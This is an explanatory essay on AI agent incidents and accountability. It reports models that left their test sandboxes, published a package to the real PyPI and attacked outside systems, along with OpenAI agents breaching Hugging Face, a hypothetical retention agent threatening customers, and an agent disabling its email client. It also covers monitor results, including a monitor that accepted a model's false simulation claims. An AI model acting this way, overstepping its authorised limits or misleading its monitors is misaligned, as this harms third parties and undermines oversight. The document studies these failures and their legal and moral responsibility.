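Mythos 5 took the most extensive steps. It published its package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried many providers, looked for a phone number, and tried to get money to pay for one before it found a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it.

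In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped on its own after realising its target was real.

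This account relied heavily on what the models wrote. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026. Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what Claude believed. By 31 August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

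### What the September reruns found

In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and explains that it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly. By September its researchers had questioned the models at different points in the transcripts, examined their internal activity, and rerun them with edited evidence.

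They also showed pieces of evidence from two of the incidents, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same models:

| Model | Called the evidence real during the incident | Called it real when shown it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model, while deciding whether the internet was real | 31% | 66% |

The models could evidently recognise signs of the real internet. But the comparison makes the bias look somewhat larger than it was. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 sometimes did not discuss the matter during its run. The original models' operator had also told them there was no internet access, which gave them a legitimate reason to doubt the evidence and a higher prior probability that everything was simulated.

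That prior should have weakened as the evidence built up. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at several points and asked the model about real-world effects. Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged them in about 88 per cent of answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The model acknowledged these effects less often as it became more committed to the plan, which is hard to explain as an honest reading of the evidence.

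Anthropic then tested whether believing that the internet was real would have changed what the models did:

| Model | What Anthropic added to the transcript | Acted outside the exercise without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
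| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

With signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 said it might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it carried on at much the same rate. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The explanation given in July, that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought it was in a simulation, therefore accounts for less of its behaviour than Anthropic had assumed.

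Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it stopped in most reruns where the evidence contradicted that assumption. It was reckless mostly because it didn't question whether it had permission. It raised the question in only 1.5 per cent of unedited reruns, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

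The reruns also undermined one of the more hopeful findings from July. When Anthropic restored the internal research model to the moment at which it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so its backing off in the original incident may have been chance. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and always did when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real. But inserting a neutral sentence also raised the rate, to 14 per cent, so part of any smaller effect could come from interrupting the model's reasoning.

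Another drawback of rerunning an agent from the middle of an incident is that its earlier actions stay in its record. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the models kept going partly because they had already started. The attack rates in these reruns therefore show how often a model continues an attack deep into a run like this one, and could be much higher than the rate at which it would start one.

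Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it relied on other AI models to classify most of the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it, and METR is to investigate independently. Anthropic also tested whether a monitoring system would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. When it read the reasoning, it accepted the model's claims about a simulation, much as Anthropic's staff had in July.

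### Changing the model and its training

Another way to separate an agent's disposition from its situation is to rerun the situation with a different model. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of reruns at the point where it had originally decided to publish the package, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of theirs. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had decided to attack its neighbours, so a model that behaves well in one incident may behave badly in another.

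Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test that could be run from the beginning. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 per cent of the time, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. The rate was 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than ordinary tests would give, because the software that ran the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

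In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. In the blackmail experiments, by contrast, Claude had behaved worse when it said the scenario was real. Recognising a test can evidently make a model either more careful or more reckless, so investigators cannot correct for this effect by assuming that models behave worse, or better, outside tests.

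Unlike an outside investigator, Anthropic could also change the training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version because its staff found it more usable and the two had scored similarly in safety tests. It later took a half-trained copy of the model and trained it with more of the boundary tasks. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median score was 2 for this copy and 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it has not found a single root cause.

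In a second training experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave it a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It makes OpenAI's account of its own model's training more plausible, but only a similar experiment on that model could confirm it.

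### Misconfiguration and disposition

In Anthropic's two diagnoses, the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and their dispositions explain why they kept attacking them. Mythos 5 could not have published anything on the real PyPI if the test had been sealed, and Opus 5 probably would not have published the package if it had been running instead when the decision was made. Either change could have prevented the harm, as with the retention agent's target and its broken discount tool, so the fact that one would have been enough does not show that the incident was mostly operational or mostly the model's fault.

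The open internet connection was one fault in the set-up, and the lack of a working way to quit was another. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to abandon its task without penalty, in every rerun the model quit within four turns of losing its target. A way to quit would probably have prevented the research model's attack, even with the internet open and the model's training unchanged.

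Sealing the tests would not have changed what Mythos 5 was inclined to do once online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

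## Dividing responsibility among the people behind an agent

Reruns can show that a harm had several causes, as when Anthropic's unsealed tests and its training of Mythos 5 both contributed to the attack on PyPI. They do not show how to divide responsibility among the people who set up the tests, trained the model and chose to run it. Dividing it is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. A person may have helped cause the retention agent's threats, may have had the job of preventing them, may face legal penalties for them, or may deserve moral blame. An employee who pasted the sales target into the system prompt on a manager's orders helped cause the threats, but she may have had no duty to check the agent and no reason to expect trouble. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as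 a precondition for both moral responsibility and legal liability, so this section starts with causation.

### When something counts as a cause

The usual test for whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. If the retention agent would have threatened the customer even without a harsh line in its instructions, then by this test the line was not a cause. The test fails when two things were each enough to produce the harm. If either one were removed, the other would still produce it, so the test counts neither as a cause.

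The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that copes with such cases. An investigator lists the relevant factors and writes an equation for how each one depends on the others. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a version in which a factor A caused a harm B if it meets three conditions:

1. A was present and B happened.
2. In some circumstances, which may differ from the actual ones, B depends on A: it happens with A and not without it. In those circumstances B must still follow from A even if we set any of the steps between them back to how they really went, so that the imagined changes do not do A's work for it.
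3. A contains nothing unnecessary. A harsh instruction may be a cause, but "a harsh instruction on a Tuesday" is not.

Suppose a harsh instruction and a planted command would each have produced the threat on its own. If we imagine the situation without the command, the threat depends on the instruction, so the instruction was a cause. By the same reasoning, the command was a cause too.

Chockler and Halpern define A's degree of responsibility for a harm as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depends on A. If A was not a cause, the degree is 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five people have to switch sides before one more vote decides the outcome, so k is 5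 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

### Two versions of the retention case

Suppose the threats needed three things. The company set a vague goal, the developer built no filter for threatening messages, and the company let the agent send email without anyone's approval. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no,

threat = min(vague goal, no filter, no approval)

so the threat happens only if all three are 1. Changing any of them would have prevented it, which makes k equal to 0 and gives each a degree of responsibility of 1.

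Now suppose instead that a harsh instruction would have produced the threats with any model, and that this model's trained disposition would have produced them under any instruction. Then

threat = max(harsh instruction, trained disposition)

The threat depends on the instruction only once the disposition is removed. That is one change, so k is 1 and the instruction has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as does the disposition.

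These degrees add up to 3 when the threat needs all three factors, to 1 when either of two is enough, and to 11/6 in the unanimous election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. When every factor was necessary, the company's skipping approval does not lower the developer's degree. When either of two factors was enough, the company's harsh wording halves the developer's degree, which seems too generous if the disposition would have produced the threats anyway. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

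Real agents behave less predictably than these equations suggest. In the earlier discount tool example, the agent threatened customers in 60 per cent of runs with the broken tool and 5 per cent with a working one. If those rates apply to the original incident, the chance that a working tool would have prevented the threat is at least 55 in 60, or about 92 per cent. The chance that a limit on complaints would have prevented it is at least 56 in 60, or about 93 per cent. Each fault was therefore very probably critical, although neither produced a threat every time.

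### What a party could have expected

A degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but people have to act before they know them. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Yet all ten made the same choice with the same information, so Chockler and Halpern give each of them a degree of blame of 1/10. They define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear:

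blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

where the sum runs over the situations the person thought possible before acting.

Suppose the developer that left out the filter was sure that operators would set vague goals, but thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that an operator would skip approval. If the operator requires approval, no threat goes out and the missing filter's degree of responsibility is 0. If the operator skips approval, it is 1. The developer's blame for omitting the filter is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

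An obvious objection is that this rewards ignorance, since a developer that never asks how customers use its model can honestly think the risk is small. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by letting us replace what a person believed with what they ought to have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. By the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for the death is zero. But if the danger was well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked, and by that standard the blame is high. With invented figures, the developer's blame could vary just as widely:

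| Beliefs used in the calculation | Chance of no approval | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|
| What it believed before release | 10% | 0.1 |
| What its own customer records would have shown | 60% | 0.6 |
| What everyone knows after the threat | 100% | 1 |

Hindsight is a poor standard because it puts full blame on nearly everyone who contributed. Most of the disagreement will be about the middle row, where we can't determine by arithmetic whether the developer had a duty to look at its records.

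The result also depends on how broadly we describe the harm. If 20 operators all set vague goals and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of skipping approval, the chance that at least one skips it is 88 per cent. The developer's blame is 0.1 for the threats sent to one particular company's customers, but 0.88 for the broader outcome that at least one company's customers receive threats. A developer with thousands of operators should plan for the careless ones, even if it expects most to be careful.

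### Arguing about the model

Two investigators can agree on the definition and still get different answers because they write different equations. Suppose the harsh instruction led the agent to threaten a customer at eleven o'clock, and a planted command that would have produced the same threat reached the agent at noon. With only three variables (instruction, command and threat), each cause gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the investigator adds variables to record which cause set off the threat, the command gets 0 because it came too late. The instruction gets 1, or 1/2 if we exclude the scenario in which the command arrives first and fails. Chockler and Halpern find the same pattern when two children throw rocks at a bottle and one hits it first.

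Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no right causal model and regards this as an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model better describes the world, as they already do in court. He also points out that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a man's lung cancer. Likewise, an inquiry that leaves out how the developer trained the agent cannot find that the training was a cause of the harm.

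The measure also has gaps. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a manager who wrote the harsh instruction to frighten people has the same degree of responsibility as one who wrote it carelessly. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, though the second may reasonably feel less responsible. However, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged members of a group that had played a counting game. The measure predicted their judgements better than the simple test of whether the result would have happened anyway.

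### The responsibility gap

In the retention case, several people's choices caused the harm, and at least some of them could have done better. A more troubling possibility is that people contributed to a harm and none of them deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces his argument to the makers' lack of control over machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, asking whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could fairly answer for a war crime. Put together, the argument runs:

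1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, so its makers can neither control nor foresee all of it.
3. Nor can the people who use it. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon does not pick its targets.
4. The machine can't deserve blame either. Sparrow argued that punishing it would make no sense, because it cannot suffer.
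5. For some harms, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias thought society would have to give up autonomous learning machines or live with a responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Critics reply that designers chose to take the risk, even if they did not choose the act. We blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend even if she could not have predicted the particular car coming the other way. By 2026 developers knew from their own tests that agents sometimes overstepped their limits when they could not meet a target honestly, so a company that gives such an agent an email account chooses to expose its customers to that risk. This is a good answer to premises 2 and 3 for any foreseeable kind of harm. But it justifies blaming the company for taking the risk, which is not obviously the same as blaming it as if it had written the threats.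 It also does not apply where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was a real surprise.

Another answer is to blame organisations. Perhaps nobody at the retention company knew both that the discount tool was broken and that the agent could send email unsupervised, but the company had both facts. Porter and colleagues follow what they call the prevailing view, that institutions can be morally responsible. They hold that AI systems cannot be, because these systems are unable to choose not to act as they do. However, they think that an institution's moral agency ultimately comes down to that of its members. If no member knew enough to deserve blame, it is hard to see where the company's blame would come from, unless somebody there should have made sure that one person knew both facts.

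Some philosophers deny that AI creates any special gap in responsibility, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites an article whose title states that denial. On this view, we can blame anyone who was careless, and if nobody was, the harm was an accident, like a brake failure that no inspection would have caught. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the rule for ordinary machines, under which the operator is usually responsible for what the machine does and the manufacturer sometimes is if the machine departs from its specification. It warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may spread so widely that it loses its force. The rule is also harder to apply when the specification, like Anthropic's constitution, mostly calls for good judgement.

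It seems right to deny that there is a responsibility gap in the case of the retention agent, since its operator and developer could both have taken ordinary precautions. If a gap exists, it is probably narrower than Matthias feared, and it should shrink as developers learn what their agents tend to do.

### Someone who understood the system

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the problem into a requirement that designers can meet in advance. They argued that people have meaningful control over a system only if its acts are traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) notes that UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, similarly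 recommends that humans always bear ultimate responsibility for what AI systems do. The recommendation can't guarantee that organisations actually put someone in charge.

The retention agent would probably fail this tracing condition because the knowledge needed to meet it is split between the developer and the subscription company, and nobody has combined it. The developer's engineers may know that the model tends to press people, but they have never heard of the subscription company. The company's sales manager knows the customers, but not how the model responds when given only a target. OpenAI had a related problem when staff saw agents using a message board before the leaders who handled incidents understood its significance.

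Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, give a smaller example from a two-week laboratory study. An agent trying to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites the study as evidence that responsibility for what followed would not clearly fall on the owner, the company that supplied the model or the people who talked to the agent. But the researchers had given the agents unrestricted command of their machines and invited colleagues to try to break them, so someone evidently understood the risk. A small business that installed the same software from a website might not understand it.

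An organisation could also meet the condition on paper by naming a person with little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Uber safety driver only partly fits this description, because she was inattentive. If the retention company had asked one employee to approve 400 emails an hour, she would have been the named approver of every threat, with only nine seconds to check each email. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want the organisation that deploys an agent to answer for it, while practitioners say that such organisations struggle to oversee every agent and decision.

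Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places responsibility, as a matter of principle, close to the harmful act. Whoever receives an output and could refuse it is responsible for accepting it. On this view, the retention agent's owner ultimately answers for the threat, because the agent's software did not have to send what the model wrote. The principle gives a quick answer, but someone who could refuse an output in theory may lack the time or knowledge to recognise a bad one. Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere could change how responsibility is divided. Chockler and Halpern's measure does not depend on position in the chain, so the developer's missing filter can have a degree of responsibility of 1 even though it came first.

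### Calling agents "rogue"

After the Hugging Face intrusion, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether people had lost control, under the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismissed the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word lets companies escape responsibility for acts they neither expected nor restricted. He was writing about other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had got into Australian and US government databases. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told the agents where to stop but had not built a barrier to enforce that limit.

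Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make the fullest case against calling a model rogue or misaligned. They argue that a model has no independent intent, and that these words make an ordinary failure of safeguards look like a mystery. They list what OpenAI's staff and managers did over 64 days, including the decisions to keep the test running in June and to resume it in July. The company confirmed on 20 July that its own models were involved, but it took three days to shut down the research models, and on 29 July it found one last copy still running. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did risk building the company's defence for it.

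People who study models' behaviour can reply that a company cannot repair a fault it has not found. Sealing Anthropic's tests, for example, would not have changed what Mythos 5 was inclined to do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues write that outputs are "simply the result" of human processes and decisions. That is equally true of harmless outputs, so no one can use it to work out which decisions to change.

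Studying a model can strengthen the case against the people who manage it. Anthropic's research into Mythos 5's reasoning led back to its staff's choice of which version to release. The risk is that an inquiry examines the agent's disposition but not the decisions behind it. The outside investigation at OpenAI is open to this criticism because its agreed questions were limited.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) lists several barriers to accountability, including the number of people involved, companies' incentives to avoid transparency, and the mistaken belief that AI systems are moral agents. Yet it is hard to describe what hundreds of agents did without verbs such as "decided". Shapira and colleagues use such verbs as shorthand for behaviour they observed and reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions.

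### How people assign cause and blame

Whether blaming an agent actually lets people off is partly an empirical question. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen it. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to anything. Different groups read different stories, and their average ratings for blame were:

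| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money; the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money; the developer had skipped proper safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The user orders the hacking; the developer had ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money; the story describes the AI as two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool that acts) | Not mentioned |

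When the story had no developer, participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the crime. Whether the AI chose the goal as well as the method made almost no difference. But participants blamed people more than machines for the same act. When an AI system asked a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank, blame averaged 94 for him and 26 for the AI.

Participants also seemed to divide blame among the causes, which Chockler and Halpern's measure does not do. Under that measure, each necessary cause keeps a degree of responsibility of 1 when another is added. When a careless developer was added to the story, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36, although in this version he also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's rating did not change significantly. Describing the AI as a language model and a separate tool reduced the user's blame further, to 28, though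 his actions were the same. Whether an investigator describes an agent as one system or several parts could therefore affect how harshly people judge its user.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI had acted on its own. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking whether anyone would deserve blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Participants also read, in the story about the skipped tests, that experts said proper tests could have anticipated the failure. A better test of the gap would include a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

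The results are more relevant to the dispute over "rogue" agents. Participants blamed the developer heavily even when the AI had chosen to commit the crime, so seeing the agent as a culprit did not stop them from blaming the company. They could blame the company only because the story mentioned its failure. Leaving management's decisions out of an account may therefore protect a company more than calling its agent rogue, though the experiments were not designed to test the effect of that word.

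Jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors redistribute the fault they would have given the AI, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories, one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

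Much of the AI's share of the blame did not go to the company. Some of it moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it. If the retention case came before such a jury, some jurors who could no longer blame the agent might decide that the customer should have known she owed nothing.

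## How the law assigns liability for an agent's acts

A court can't fine an AI system or order it to pay damages. The customer who received the retention agent's threat therefore needs a legal rule that makes a person or company liable for what the agent did. Most such rules belong to tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs others have done them. Criminal law lets the state punish offenders, but usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind.

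| Route | What someone has to prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant had a duty to take care and didn't, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Earlier complaints and warnings, test results, the cost of the missing precaution |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Tests of the product, comparison with a safer version, the warnings that came with it |
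| Responsibility for those who act on one's behalf | Whoever did the wrong was working for the defendant and doing that job | Standing instructions, permissions, evidence of the goal behind the act |
| Crimes of intent | The accused committed or caused the act with the state of mind that the offence requires | Orders, staff messages, records of who knew what and when |

The details differ between countries and between US states. What follows is broadly American law, apart from the European rules on defective products.

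### Negligence

The subscription company set a sales target, gave the agent an email account and let it write to customers without approval. To win a negligence claim, the customer has to show that a reasonable company would have taken more care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, which some courts still use as a guide. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

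B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that paying someone to approve the emails costs $8,000 a year, and that an unsupervised agent has a 5 per cent chance of doing $300,000 worth of harm. P × L is then $15,000, so the company should have paid for approval. If the chance of harm was only 1 per cent, P × L is $3,000 and the company was entitled to save its money.

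The two sides would therefore argue mostly about P, and the company's records could settle the argument. If three customers complained about threats in March and the company left the agent running until June, it could hardly claim that the risk had looked like 1 per cent.

The developer's test results could help either side. If they showed the model bullying people whenever it had a target and no limits, the developer knew about the danger. But if the developer also warned operators and advised them to approve every email before it was sent, it could argue that the company had ignored a clear warning. A developer that ran no tests could still be liable, because the court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found out.

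The customer also has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, and rerunning the agent could help her show this. In the earlier example, repairing the discount tool would very probably have prevented the threat. If a repair had reduced the rate of threats only from 60 to 40 per cent, the chance that it would have prevented this threat could be as low as one in three, and she might lose even though the company had been careless. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such cases to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Some American courts compensate patients in that position for the lost chance of recovery.

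Her injury may be a bigger obstacle. She was frightened but paid nothing, and American courts restrict negligence claims for distress alone. A claim under consumer-protection law, based on the false statement that she owed money, might suit her better.

### Product liability

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake disc, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. To prove a design defect, a claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

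American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants had to prove negligence by particular people. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay find that courts increasingly regard this approach as incomplete for AI systems and look at how the company designed the product. In their main example, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that product-liability claims against a chatbot company over a teenager's death could proceed.

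Herbosch would class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare the retention customer from having to prove carelessness. But a factory can compare a cracked disc with its drawings or with another disc, while similar comparisons may not reveal a defect in a model, because every copy is the same and the data may be exactly what the developer chose. If the retention agent became pushy because people had rated persuasive answers highly, its training worked as planned, and the fault looks more like a design defect.

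The customer would then need evidence of a safer alternative. An experiment like Anthropic's on Mythos 5, in which extra training on respecting boundaries reduced the model's biased reasoning, could show that one was available. She could not run such an experiment herself, so her case would depend heavily on getting the developer's records.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face intrusion less well. Its rules mostly concern products that a company sells or otherwise supplies, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

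### Acting on someone's behalf

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. An AI agent is not an employee, and American law has traditionally regarded a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Whether the agent is treated like an employee or like a tool, the claim is against its operator. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

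Contract law already allows for software that acts without a person's involvement. Gervais and Nay explain that two American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", and that the decision to deploy the system counts as the intent a contract requires. If the retention agent promised the customer six months free, the company would probably have to honour the promise, even though nobody there had approved it.

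For wrongs such as threats, the agent's goal could affect whether the company is liable. An employee who bullies customers to meet a sales target is still doing the job. But if the retention agent was following a command that an outsider had planted in an email, the company could argue that the agent was no longer acting for it. The customer might then have to rely on negligence and prove that the company should have screened the agent's inbox. The developer is less likely to be sued as the agent's employer, because the agent was working for the subscription company.

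### Crimes of intent

The *Model Penal Code*, an influential model for American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. The company's sales manager could have had any of them:

| State of mind | What the manager did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Told the agent to frighten customers | The system prompt |
| Knowledge | Saw the threats, knew they would continue, and left the agent running | Records of which messages the manager opened |
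| Recklessness | Realised that the agent might be threatening people and chose not to look | Complaints, and the manager's replies to colleagues |
| Negligence | Never thought about it, but should have | Published warnings, ordinary practice at similar companies |

An offence such as extortion typically requires an intention to get something through a threat. A manager who wrote only "Reduce cancellations" did not have that intention, even if the agent's emails would have been criminal if a person had sent them. The same records could still support a civil claim, which usually requires less certainty and no proof of intent.

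### Whose intent counts

During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. If an employee had written that before breaking in, prosecutors could have used it against the employee and possibly the company. American law can attribute employees' intent to their company when they commit crimes in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent's apparent intent should be treated similarly.

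Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that AI programs lack intentions but create risks for people. They would therefore judge the people and organisations behind an AI system by objective standards, mainly what a reasonable person would have done. They also argue that replacing a human worker with AI should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A company whose software threatens customers should be no better off than if an employee had threatened them.

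Comparing an agent with a person works well for threats, which any employee would know to avoid. It is less useful for mistakes that no person would make, or for a system that does far better than people on average but occasionally fails in bizarre ways. It also works poorly for crimes that require actual intent, because under a purely objective standard a court could convict someone of a deliberate crime for being careless.

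Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has always depended on more than a person's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm, although he insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts could similarly treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people the agent was working for, without making the agent a legal person or deciding whether it was conscious.

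They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that machines can have intentions, but acknowledge in another note that one of Ayres and Balkin's strategies is to ascribe intent. The two positions are similar in that both would make people and companies answer for the harm.

One difficulty with attribution is deciding which person or company to hold liable. The retention agent's threat may have resulted from both the operator's target and the developer's training, though neither the operator nor the developer asked for it. Another difficulty is that a company could become guilty of deliberate hacking because of text that a model generated and nobody at the company read. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. These would focus on a human decision to run a dangerous system, which seems fairer than treating the agent's written reasoning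 as the company's own.

### Whether tort law needs an overhaul

Herbosch argues that AI systems mostly resemble traditional products, and he rejects the common view that they are too unpredictable for ordinary tort law. He thinks the law needs refinements for systems that are especially complex or opaque, or that bring large benefits to people other than the developer. In the last case, a developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might withhold a useful product. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from those who have no say, such as a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using one. The retention customer is more like the patient, since the company chose the agent and she only received its emails.

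The argument is persuasive for the retention case, where a court would ask familiar questions about a known risk and an easy precaution. However, Herbosch limited it to systems that perform specific tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their assigned task and divided the work among hundreds of copies. Under tort law, courts can still ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but few judges will have experience of what reasonable care looks like when testing such agents. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects "a lot of confusing case law" unless legislators make the rules clearer.

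### California's rule on autonomy

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has prevented a company from defending itself by saying that its AI system acted on its own. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system, so it would apply to both the retention agent's developer and its operator.

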